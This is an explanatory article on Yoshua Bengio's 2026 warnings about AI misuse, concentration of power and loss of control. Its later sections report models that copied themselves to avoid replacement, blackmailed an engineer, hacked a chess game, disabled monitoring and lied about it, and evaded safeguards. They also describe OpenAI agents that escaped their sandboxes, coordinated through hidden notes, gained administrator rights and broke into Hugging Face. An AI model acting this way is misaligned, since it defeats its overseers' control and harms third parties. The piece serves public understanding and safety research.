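# Yoshua Bengio's warning that the world is "racing towards huge dangers" from AI

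## What did Yoshua Bengio say, and how did he come to say it?

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist, a professor at the Université de Montréal and one of the founders of deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots. On 24 November 2026, CBS News published an interview with him, reported by Shaun Raviv, as *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. It ran in the MoneyWatch section with a video segment, *AI: Who's keeping it in check?* CBS summarized the piece by saying that Bengio helped bring generative AI (AI that produces text, images and other material) into the world and now worries that society isn't ready for what's coming.

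Bengio uses "dangers" to mean mainly AI systems that act on goals nobody intended and that people can no longer stop, though he also worries about people misusing AI and about the power it could give whoever controls it. "Racing" refers to the competition among a few companies, and between the United States and China, to build more capable systems before anyone knows how to control them. He has made versions of this argument in essays, speeches and interviews since 2023.

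Raviv is a Tarbell Fellow. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that supports news coverage of AI, funds his post, and CBS discloses this next to his byline. Such funding can influence which subjects a newsroom covers, but it doesn't affect Bengio's views, which anyone can check against three years of his own writing.

### The career behind the warning

Deep learning is a way of training neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation, arranged in layers, whose result depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. "Deep" refers to the number of layers. To train the network, programmers give it examples, measure how wrong its output is, and have a computer adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this process many times.

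Modern language models all use two ideas from Bengio's research, word embeddings and attention. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers. Words that people use in similar ways get similar lists, so a network can apply some of what it learns about "cat" to "kitten". The World Economic Forum (2026) credits word embeddings with transforming how machines translate and understand language. Attention lets a network give different weights to the other words in a passage as it processes each word. Bengio wrote in an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, that his work on attention gave rise to the transformer, the network design that large language models use.

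Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, and journalists often call them the "godfathers" of AI. They disagree about the danger. Hinton, like Bengio, grew alarmed after the chatbot ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while LeCun has said that today's systems pose no catastrophic risk (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*).

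Bengio founded Mila, a nonprofit AI research institute in Montreal. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks, whose second edition came out in 2026. He and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which presented its preliminary findings at a United Nations briefing before the July 2026 talks on AI governance in Geneva. He also runs LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in 2025 to build a safer kind of AI. He has stayed out of industry, and in a 2023 profile in TIME he described himself as "really an academic at heart".

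CBS News and Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in 2026 for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes career advice and a podcast, both call him the most cited living scientist. Citations reflect how much other researchers have built on his work. They are decent evidence that he understands how AI systems function, but weaker evidence of his judgment about forecasting or politics, which much of his warning concerns. At the start of his 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio acknowledged that he was not an ethics expert and said he would really like somebody to convince him there was no need to worry.

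### How companies make a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. A few large companies build them in two main stages, and Bengio's case against current AI is based on what happens in each.

Engineers begin by collecting a huge body of human-written text, such as books, web pages and computer code. They then give a network one stretch of text after another, and each time it assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) If the network gave probability *p* to the word that actually comes next, the training program computes a penalty of −ln *p*, which is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The program then adjusts the parameters so that the same prediction would get a slightly smaller penalty next time. This stage is called pretraining, and it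 teaches the network more than grammar, because a network can't predict the next line of a proof or a quarrel very well without some working model of how proofs and quarrels go.

The result is a model that imitates human writing. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* observes that some of the people who wrote the text were expressing goals, so the model can also learn the pattern of pursuing a goal.

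A model trained only to imitate text might respond to a question with three more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. To make it a useful assistant, developers put it through a second stage, post-training, which typically uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The model attempts a task many times. A person, another model or an automatic test scores each attempt, and the training program changes the parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers use this method to get models to follow instructions, behave safely and solve hard problems in mathematics and programming. But the model gets only a score, rather than the right answer that every pretraining example contains, so training can also reinforce high-scoring behaviour that the designers didn't intend.

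In RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, Bengio treats autonomous action by AI agents as the central threat. An AI agent is a model that acts through software tools over many steps to complete a task, whereas a chatbot stops once it has answered. Developers connect the model to a tool such as a web browser or a command line and run it in a loop. The model issues a command, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back into the model's input before the model issues the next command. An agent asked to repair a faulty program may spend hours opening files, running tests, changing lines and running the tests again, with no person looking at each step.

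### Before and after ChatGPT

Bengio began his research in 1986 and says that for most of the years since, his interest was purely scientific. He wanted to know how intelligence works and suspected that a few simple principles might explain it, as in physics. His results were so far below human ability that he didn't think about dual use, the potential for the same discovery to serve good and bad ends. When industry took up deep learning, he turned to its social effects. His discussions with social scientists led to the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017 and 2018, and from 2020 to 2022 he led a working group on responsible AI at the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative. At the time, the changes he had in mind were rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

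Bengio already knew the idea that people could lose control of a superhuman AI. He had read *Human Compatible*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, before it came out in 2019, and followed its argument about machines that don't behave as people intend, but he still thought AI research was on a good course. Human-level AI looked decades or centuries away to him, and the systems in his own laboratory were so much less capable than people that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He expected society to gain large benefits well before any danger arrived. He also thought that if the eventual technology was going to look quite different from existing networks, nobody could design safety mechanisms for it yet. He was glad that some people studied AI safety and content to leave it to them.

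In 2023 Bengio noted that these arguments remained common among AI researchers. He gave a less flattering explanation of his old position in a 2026 open letter to researchers at AI companies, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*. He wrote that he had played down his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the possibility that his life's work might do harm, and that he "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning". His 2023 essay hints at the same admission when he describes himself as "somehow looking the other way". The essay is probably a better source for what he believed before 2023, because in the letter he asks readers to consider leaving their jobs, and his confession of self-deception encourages them to look for the same thing in themselves.

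ChatGPT changed Bengio's mind, but not immediately. At first he looked for its failures, and found odd cases in which it wrote incoherently. He took these as a sign that the model was still far from what psychologists call system 2 reasoning, which is slow and deliberate rather than quick and intuitive. Within a month or two, its abilities impressed him more than its failures reassured him. The best systems had largely mastered language, which neither he nor many of his colleagues had expected. Then OpenAI, which made ChatGPT, released GPT-4, which was visibly better at reasoning. Bengio thought it likely that the basic design hadn't changed, and that the gains came from more computing power, longer training and more or better data.

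For over two years, Bengio had been working on a way to train large networks that might close the remaining gap in deliberate reasoning. Scale had already brought the field far, and he could see a plausible way to close that gap, so he changed his estimate for human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to 5 to 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. Counted from 2023, that means 2028 to 2043.

An argument from Hinton made the revised date more worrying. He argued that AI would go on to surpass the human level even if it only ever used the same principles as human intelligence, because copies of a program running on digital hardware can share what they have learned far faster than people can. Many computers can learn from different data in parallel and pool the results, while human speech carries about 39 bits per second.

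Bengio's concern grew during the winter and spring of 2023. He signed the public letter calling for more caution over systems more powerful than GPT-4, and testified before the US Senate about the dangers of AI. After reading further into AI safety research, he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable, and that the field, himself included until then, was racing to build such agents anyway. The rest of his case depends on this conclusion. He was thus already using the word "racing" more than three years before the CBS interview. He told TIME that the situation "looks desperate for humanity", but objected when the BBC wrote in a headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work. He wrote that he had never used the word, and had been trying to describe how hard it is to question a career on which one has built an identity.

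The 2023 essay also sets a standard for discussing AI risk, and Bengio's own warnings should be held to it. He wrote that researchers should avoid claims they can't support as scientists, but take precautions under uncertainty as decision-makers. He illustrated this with a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi about what it meant to be conservative. Fermi gave a nuclear chain reaction a 10 per cent chance and thought the cautious course was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and prepare. Bengio sides with Szilard on action, but he also wrote that expressing certainty of coming doom is incompatible with an open mind.

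### LawZero

On 3 June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal. He became its president and scientific director, and planned to step down as scientific director of Mila to concentrate on it, according to The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems*. LawZero (2025) said in its launch announcement that it had a technical team of more than 15 researchers and that its nonprofit structure was meant to protect it from market and government pressure. Mila had housed the project in its early phase. Donors included the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, the investor Jaan Tallinn, and the grantmakers Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences. Nolan (2025), in *AI godfather Yoshua Bengio says current AI models are showing dangerous behaviors*, put the money raised at $30 million, which was tiny compared with the budgets of the companies whose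 products worried him.

By then Bengio could cite experiments as well as arguments, and he listed several in *Introducing LawZero*. One AI model learned that a new version would replace it and covertly copied its own code into the system where the new version was going to run. Anthropic's Claude 4 chose in a test to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Another model, about to lose a game of chess, hacked the computer to win. Bengio called these results early warning signs, which is fair as long as one remembers that researchers had set up the situations. The experiments show that models can behave this way, but they do not measure how often models do so in ordinary use.

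In the same post, Bengio used an analogy that he returned to in talks. Someone is driving loved ones up a new mountain road in thick fog, with no signs or guardrails, towards an unclaimed prize at the top. Taking a turn too fast could put the car in a ditch or send it over a cliff. Other drivers want the prize too, so everyone speeds up. Bengio objects to going so fast with so little visibility, but he leaves open whether there is a safe way up.

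LawZero is his attempt to find one. He wants to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system trained to give honest probabilities and not to pursue goals in the world. It could serve first as a guardrail, a separate check that blocks an agent's proposed actions when they are likely to cause harm.

### From "within 10 years" to "a big margin"

Four months after the launch, Bengio was in the news because he appeared to predict human extinction by 2035. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, retold his *Wall Street Journal* interview for the magazine *Fortune* under a headline that placed the risk "within 10 years". In the article itself, Bengio makes a much milder claim than extinction by 2035. He expects that major risks from AI models could start to appear in five to ten years, and advises people to prepare in case they come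 sooner. His statement about machines far smarter than people, with their own drive for self-preservation, is conditional.

He also gave a reason for acting that doesn't depend on the date. He argued that extinction and the destruction of democracies are such terrible outcomes that people should refuse to run even a 1 per cent risk of them. This is the same kind of caution as Szilard's, but with a number. Someone who holds this view will sound the alarm whether they think the risk is 1 per cent or 60 per cent, so nobody can tell from the strength of Bengio's language how probable he thinks a catastrophe is.

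In January 2026, Bengio told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. Three years earlier, he said, he had felt "desperate" because he didn't know how to fix the problem. He credited the change to his work at LawZero, which had made him "very confident" that developers could build AI without hidden goals or agendas. He said a line of thinking had gradually persuaded him, rather than a single breakthrough, and conceded that few others who worry about catastrophic risk share his confidence. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he summarized the idea as "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". He thought this would need only a different training objective and a different way of processing the data.

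By the autumn the headlines were alarming again, and on 16 September AFP quoted Bengio as saying "we're losing control". In the full remark, he was explaining that companies had a reason for "saying this is going too fast, that we're losing control". He was partly reporting what AI developers had begun to admit, and he agreed with them. Two months earlier, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without authorisation. Bengio took the matter to the UN Security Council on 23 September. The CBS interview in which he warned of "huge dangers" followed two months later.

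### Is he optimistic or alarmed?

Bengio's shifts in tone can be explained without assuming that he changed his mind twice in a year or adjusted his message to the audience. He thinks a good outcome requires a technical method for making AI safe, which somebody has to finish developing before dangerous systems arrive and which the companies and governments in charge have to use. His optimism in January was about whether such a method exists, while his alarm in November was about whether it would be ready in time and used.

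Someone can hold both views without contradiction. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance that a workable method exists rises from 40 to 90 per cent, while the chance that it arrives in time and comes into use falls from 50 to 20 per cent. The chance that all of this happens then falls from 20 per cent (0.4 × 0.5) to 18 per cent (0.9 × 0.2), so the outlook is slightly worse even though the research has gone very well.

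Bengio's own words mostly support this reading. Even in January he told Goldman that a technical solution would not be enough, because a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons". The same month, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, he warned that society was ignoring the ways AI can fail and that the consequences could be catastrophic. He expresses both attitudes in a World Economic Forum interview from early 2026. He says that if AIs could copy themselves across many computers "we would be in trouble", since nobody could simply pull the plug. When the interviewer, Robin Pomeroy, then suggests that Bengio may have a solution and asks to hear about it, he replies, "Absolutely."

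Bengio's letter of October 2026 is the best evidence of his views, because he wrote it himself at the height of the alarm. In it he accuses the companies of relentlessly pushing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. He does not expect sufficient government regulation in time. Yet he also writes that he has "never been more confident" of being on a path to AI that stays under human control. He adds that what he and others like him lack "is time, and people like you". He was, if anything, more confident than he had been in January, though also more alarmed.

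Bengio's sense of how long the world has did change during 2026. In January he was hopeful about timing as well. He told Goldman he was "more and more confident" that the work could succeed in "a reasonable number of years", early enough that it "might" have an effect before misaligned AI caused terrible problems. By October his concern was a lack of time. In the months between, agents had acted against instructions outside the laboratory, and companies had kept up their pace. But the change began before the summer's incidents. When the International AI Safety Report appeared early in the year, he told Transformer, in *Yoshua Bengio: ‘The ball is in policymakers’ hands’* (2026), that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". GZERO Media's *Yoshua Bengio: AI is moving faster than our ability to govern it* records him arguing in July that the technology was advancing faster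 than the institutions meant to govern it.

Bengio leads LawZero, the organisation developing Scientist AI, the solution he is confident in, and several of these statements coincided with its business. The January interview came out on the day LawZero announced its board, which includes the historian Yuval Noah Harari. AFP spoke to him the day before Canada and Germany awarded LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars. The October letter is a recruiting letter. An urgent danger and a promising remedy together make a good case for funding the remedy, so his confidence in Scientist AI needs support from results. This doesn't mean he is insincere. His alarm about AI predates LawZero by two years, and in 2023, when he had no remedy to offer, he was gloomier than he is now.

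He has largely kept to the standard he set himself. His strongest claim in the autumn of 2026 came at a meeting at UN headquarters. *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026) reports that he called it "almost certain" that some AIs will become smart enough to get through human defences if capabilities keep growing and "we don't solve alignment", the problem of getting AI to behave as people intend. He described the destruction of humanity to AFP as "an extreme", added that even the shutdown of a banking system would be very serious, and ended on the hope that people could still steer the technology towards democratic values. In that interview he asked for time for society "to put in place what needs to be put in place". Two months later, CBS summarised him as worried that society isn't ready, which is the same complaint.

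## Which dangers does he mean?

*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given on 23 September 2026, names three global threats: catastrophic misuse ("for example by terrorists"), concentration of power, and loss of control of AI. In misuse, a person directs an AI system to hurt others. Power becomes concentrated when a company, a government, or a faction inside either uses AI to escape everyone else's checks. In loss of control, nobody intends the harm, because the system is acting on a goal its makers never gave it and they can't stop it.

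The distinction matters because solving one danger can leave another in place. An AI that always obeyed its owner would remove the danger of losing control, but it would also be very useful to a dictator.

Bengio told the Council that the dangers are "real and imminent". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that he chairs, is the best place to check this. It assesses research published before December 2025, with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. According to a disclaimer, the text doesn't necessarily represent the chair's views, and its tone is noticeably calmer than that of his speeches. It is also a year old, and some of its reassurances no longer hold.

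### Misuse

For misuse to end in catastrophe, someone who wants to cause mass harm has to get access to a capable model whose safeguards fail or are missing. The model has to help them more than an internet search would. They then have to carry out the attack in the real world, against whatever defences exist.

Attackers have made the most progress using AI in cyberattacks. To break into a network, an attacker typically finds a target and a weakness in its software, writes code to exploit that weakness, and tries to stay inside long enough to steal or destroy something. AI can help with several of these steps, and Bengio and colleagues found it particularly good at spotting weaknesses and writing malicious code. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, along with some that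 were already there. Criminals can buy ready-made AI attack tools on underground markets, and AI developers report that groups linked to governments use their models.

Until 2026, cyberattacks that used AI still needed people to direct them. In November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had automated 80 to 90 per cent of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. Bengio cited what appears to be the same case to Transformer, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had allegedly used Anthropic's Claude Code in its attacks. He argued that AI's usefulness to hackers had grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block them.

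Bengio and colleagues also wrote that nobody had reported a real attack that AI conducted from start to finish. That stopped being true in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* calls this the first known case of a model apparently carrying out an entire cyberattack on its own, though mostly with techniques that human attackers already use. No criminal was behind it, so it isn't an example of misuse. But a criminal with a model that capable would need far less help from skilled people.

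It is harder to say whether AI has made attacks more damaging overall. Attacks that exploit people's identities, such as phishing, rose by 32 per cent in the first half of 2025, and Bengio and colleagues thought AI very likely contributed to the trend in phishing and deepfakes. The volume of data stolen by ten major families of ransomware (software that locks or steals files until the victim pays) rose by 92.7 per cent, but they judged AI's part in that rise to be limited and probably secondary. Better detection can also increase the number of recorded attacks when the actual number hasn't changed.

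Up to the end of 2025, AI had mostly made existing kinds of attack faster or larger, and had not created new ones. To cause a catastrophe, attackers would have to knock out many essential systems at once, such as power and water, and keep them out. The Hugging Face break-in was far smaller. According to Recorded Future, Hugging Face said the agents reached only five datasets of customer content. It is also unclear whether attackers gain more from AI than defenders do, because a tool that finds a flaw can help defenders fix it before attackers use it. One disadvantage for defenders is that a hospital or power company needs assurance that an AI tool is reliable before relying on it, while a criminal can just try it.

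Biological weapons could do far more harm, but the evidence is much more limited. Models clearly have the knowledge. In one study, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures, a practical skill that people usually learn by working in a lab. Safeguards against such requests have improved, but researchers have got past them by claiming to be doing legitimate research or by using alternative terms.

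It is much less clear whether this knowledge would help a novice make a weapon. Researchers investigate this with uplift studies, which compare the performance of a group given an AI model with that of a group given only the internet. Early studies found little or no effect. A more recent one, using models without the relevant safeguards, found that AI gave substantial help on tasks that stand in for steps in acquiring a weapon. Researchers use harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria, because a realistic experiment could break national security laws or the treaties that ban these weapons. The earlier studies also had few participants, and all such results become outdated quickly as models improve.

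In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards because of this risk. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had no definitive evidence that their models had crossed the danger threshold, but they added the safeguards because they couldn't rule it out.

Specialised AI tools are a separate worry. Researchers have used an AI model trained on biological data to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch, although it infects bacteria, not people. Another group surveyed 375 biological AI tools and found that only 3 per cent had any safeguards.

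An attacker must still obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures, and some experts think these barriers would defeat most novices. In a September *Straits Times* article, *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*, Lee (2026) also described making a weapon in practice as a job for experts. Bengio and colleagues describe no case of anyone building such a weapon with AI's help. The model's knowledge has been observed, and experiments give some support for its value to a novice, but the attack itself is conjecture. An outbreak would also cross borders. Bengio told the World Economic Forum that someone could use a model built in one country to start a pandemic from a second that kills people in a third.

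### Concentration of power

Bengio mentioned this threat in just two words, as part of a list, in his Security Council speech. He said more at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where he warned that people could use AI to seize power by developing new military technology or swaying public opinion, and that it could entrench a dictatorship in one country or over the whole planet. He was more worried about the politics of AI than about the technical problem. He complained to Transformer that the press and the public neglect the subject, and he gave more everyday examples, such as a company using AI to preserve a monopoly or politicians using it to tighten their hold on power against their opponents.

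Rulers have always needed other people. A government needs workers to tax, soldiers and police to enforce its orders, and officials to run its ministries, and all of them can refuse. In August 1991, the Soviet hardliners who tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev gave up within days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. Even when nobody refuses, the possibility restrains leaders, because they have to think about which orders people will carry out.

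AI could remove that restraint by doing the work that people do now. If machines did most paid jobs, a general strike would do the owners little harm, and a state could live on taxes from a few companies without keeping the population content. A commander with drones that pick their own targets would not need soldiers willing to fire on a crowd. AI agents could process the files, monitor the citizens and draft the orders, so no official would be able to stall or call a journalist. The people at the top would then need only the AI and the technicians who run it.

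Those technicians might hold a lot of power themselves. Bengio and colleagues discuss tampering, in which somebody interferes with a model's training so that it serves a hidden objective. In experiments, researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives. If one model did the work of thousands of officials, a few people who tampered with it could influence all of that work. Nobody has shown that this is feasible in practice, and some researchers expect ordinary security measures to prevent it.

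Most of the evidence concerns the first step in this chain, the concentration of AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reported that the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China had 15 per cent. Companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The panel warned that such concentration "could enable authoritarian capture", but presented this only as a possibility.

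Governments have also begun to decide who may use the most capable models. *AISN #77*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess it. Officials had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of their hacking abilities. Limiting access was a sensible precaution against misuse, but it meant that only a government and a few chosen organisations could use GPT-5.6 until OpenAI released it to the public in July.

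There is less evidence for the later steps. Bengio and colleagues found no effect of AI on overall employment, though demand for early-career workers had declined in some exposed occupations, such as writing. In experiments, AI-written material can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing, but its use for manipulation in the real world was not yet widespread. Lee notes that autonomous drones that can select targets are already a concern. No government is close to replacing its army or civil service with AI, and Bengio and colleagues do not give concentration of power its own section in their review of risks. That omission partly supports Bengio's complaint that the danger is neglected, but it also means he is relying here more on argument than on research.

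The competition that alarms him reduces this danger, at least for now. He told the World Economic Forum that all the leading American and Chinese systems reach about the same competence within six to twelve months of each other. With such short leads, no group has a new capability to itself for long. To dominate everyone else, a group would need a much larger lead, which it might gain if AI began to speed up its own development.

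Concentration of power is also hard to reduce without making misuse easier. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, give many people access to AI capabilities. But the developer can't recall them, and an attacker can remove their safeguards and run them unmonitored. Restricting access to the best models avoids these problems but leaves a few people in control of them. Bengio proposes shared international oversight, so that neither the companies nor any single government decides alone.

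### Loss of control

Whether loss of control has already happened depends on which of two definitions is used. In September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defined it as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which AI must be operating outside anyone's control and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible.

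OpenAI's agents arguably met the panel's definition for a while during the summer, since they got around network restrictions and no person directed their individual steps. They did not meet the stricter definition, because people stopped them. Bengio's gravest warnings are about cases that would meet the stricter definition. Some experts think such a case could end in human extinction, while others find the scenario implausible.

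Such an outcome would need an AI system with a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it against resistance, and surroundings that give it the opportunity. Bengio said in the panel's press release that in the Hugging Face case "all three came together in a real system, not a laboratory". The remaining steps are conjecture. The system would have to hide what it was doing, keep working on a long plan without supervision, survive attempts to shut it down, and gain enough money, computers or influence over people to defeat further attempts to stop it.

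Researchers have seen some of this behaviour in laboratory tests, where models have disabled simulated monitoring and then made false statements about it. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. At the end of 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control, partly because agents lost track of long tasks. That reason has since weakened. By July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI expected that agents could soon complete programming tasks lasting days or weeks if the trend continued.

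Unplugging the machine stops an AI system as long as the system runs only on computers that its operator knows about and controls. But a model is a set of files containing its parameters and the software that runs them, and a copy works the same way on another computer. If an agent has copied its files to other machines, switching off the original doesn't affect the copies. To stop the system, people would have to find every copy, including any on computers that belong to strangers or are in countries that won't cooperate.

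Even a very good search might fail. Suppose defenders have a 99 per cent chance of finding any given copy, and finding one doesn't help them find the next. Their chance of finding all *n* copies is then 0.99ⁿ, or about 37 per cent for 100 copies. Any copy they missed could make more. Shutting down every data centre that might be hosting a copy would be more reliable, but hospitals, banks and power companies use those data centres too.

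Copying is harder than this suggests. An agent would need to access its own files, move them out unnoticed, and pay for or break into computers powerful enough to run them. Bengio and colleagues note that current models are too large and demanding to hide inside ordinary malicious software, which should make a runaway copy easier to spot than a virus. The calculation also favors the AI by assuming that each search is independent. Copies of one model would probably behave alike, so finding one would help find the others.

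In at least one laboratory study, researchers presented files to a model as its own code and parameters, and the model copied them to new servers. Outside such set-ups, models could not reliably complete key steps, such as passing the identity checks of companies that rent out computing power. The incidents of 2026 make that obstacle look weaker. Glyn Moody (2026), writing for the technology site Techdirt, describes agents in a British government-funded security test that created fake human identities to deceive people. That skill is related to passing a company's formal checks, though not the same.

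Some critics think talk of losing control misplaces the blame. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglected an established remedy, which is to hold the company liable. OpenAI chose the environment the agents ran in, so they have a good case there, and the panel itself said the immediate lesson was about neglected basic security. Liability would give companies a reason to build stronger barriers, but they would still need a way to train an agent that doesn't try to get past them, which Bengio considers an unsolved problem.

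The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* gives no probability or date for severe loss of control. It adds that stopping the agents this time doesn't show that people will keep control of more capable ones.

### Why would a small chance be too much?

Bengio told the World Economic Forum that he is "agnostic" about whether any of these disasters will happen. He cited a poll in which many machine-learning researchers gave a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes. He called such a gamble with democracy or humanity unacceptable and said people should do whatever they can to reduce the chance to one in a million.

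Much of the appeal comes from multiplication. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 10 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, meaning the average over all possible outcomes. A 1 per cent chance amounts to 80 million, roughly the death toll of the Second World War, and a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000. By this measure, a precaution that lowers the probability of extinction by Δ*p* is worth taking if it causes fewer than Δ*p* × 8 billion deaths.

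Two other concerns don't depend on the arithmetic. Aviation became safe largely because investigators learned from crashes, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction, and a permanent world dictatorship would be nearly as final. Bengio also objects that a handful of companies and countries are gambling with everyone's lives. He told the Security Council that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all".

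The standard objection is that this reasoning can justify stopping almost anything. Techdirt filed Moody's article under the label "Pascal's-AI-wager", after the seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal, who argued that it is rational to live as a believer even if God's existence is unlikely, because heaven offers an infinite reward. If the infinite reward is replaced with an infinite loss, the same reasoning rules out any activity with even a tiny chance of ending the world. Someone could have used it against the first particle colliders, which a few people feared might create a black hole. The same logic would also forbid stopping AI, since there is some tiny probability that stopping would deprive humanity of the one tool that would have prevented a deadly pandemic.

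This objection defeats any argument that treats the loss as infinite, or that multiplies a tiny, invented probability by trillions of future lives. Bengio doesn't need to do either. If only people now alive count, a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone equals an expected loss of 8,000 lives, which a moderately useful medical technology could outweigh. Very few benefits could outweigh a 1 per cent risk, and most of those would still be available later if development slowed. The dispute is then about whether the real probability is closer to one in a hundred or one in a million, which nobody has measured.

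Some of Bengio's arguments don't need a figure, and the objection has more force against them. When the UN panel released its July report, he said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Science can't give that guarantee for many other technologies either. In September he went further and told the Security Council that developers must demonstrate to independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy. No accepted method can yet show that a frontier model's chance of causing a catastrophe is below one in a million, or even below one in a hundred. If governments required proof that a model met his one-in-a-million target, frontier development would have to stop until somebody invented such a method.

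## What did AI agents do in the 2026 incidents he cites?

In the summer of 2026, before Bengio took his demand for proof of safety to the Security Council, AI agents broke into one company's computers, flooded a neglected website and tried to trick a programmer into accepting malicious code. Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* on 11 September 2026 that the agents "took actions that would be considered as crimes if a human took them". He added that they had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to evade detection, and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified.

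The break-in at Hugging Face is the most serious and best documented of these incidents. Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI, the company responsible, published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), along with a longer technical report. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on which it worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

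Both accounts describe agents as believing, wanting and deciding things. Bengio uses similar words, which he says are shorthand for how a trained system behaves and not a claim about consciousness. The investigators based their descriptions largely on the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI gave METR these records for about 1,300 agents.

### The test

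OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can break into software. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, which proves that the break-in worked. OpenAI uses such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. Each was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no general access to the internet. Each agent was instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other route would count as a failure.

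Many of the agents had no honest way to succeed. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

OpenAI had also removed several safeguards. It had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The agents ran without the standing instructions that ChatGPT gets and without the automatic review of actions that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI did not run its chain-of-thought monitors on this test either, although it already used them on much of its training. The missing monitors are harder to excuse than the missing filters, because a monitor could have alerted staff without affecting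 the agents.

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public.

### How did the agents start working together?

The trouble began two months earlier, during training. On 8 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't open without internet access. The agent kept trying, and eventually attempted to reach the internet through an internal service that supplied agents with software. Four days later, another agent needed a missing file about proteins and left a note in the same service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May some of them had reached the internet, and a month later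 they had administrator rights over the service.

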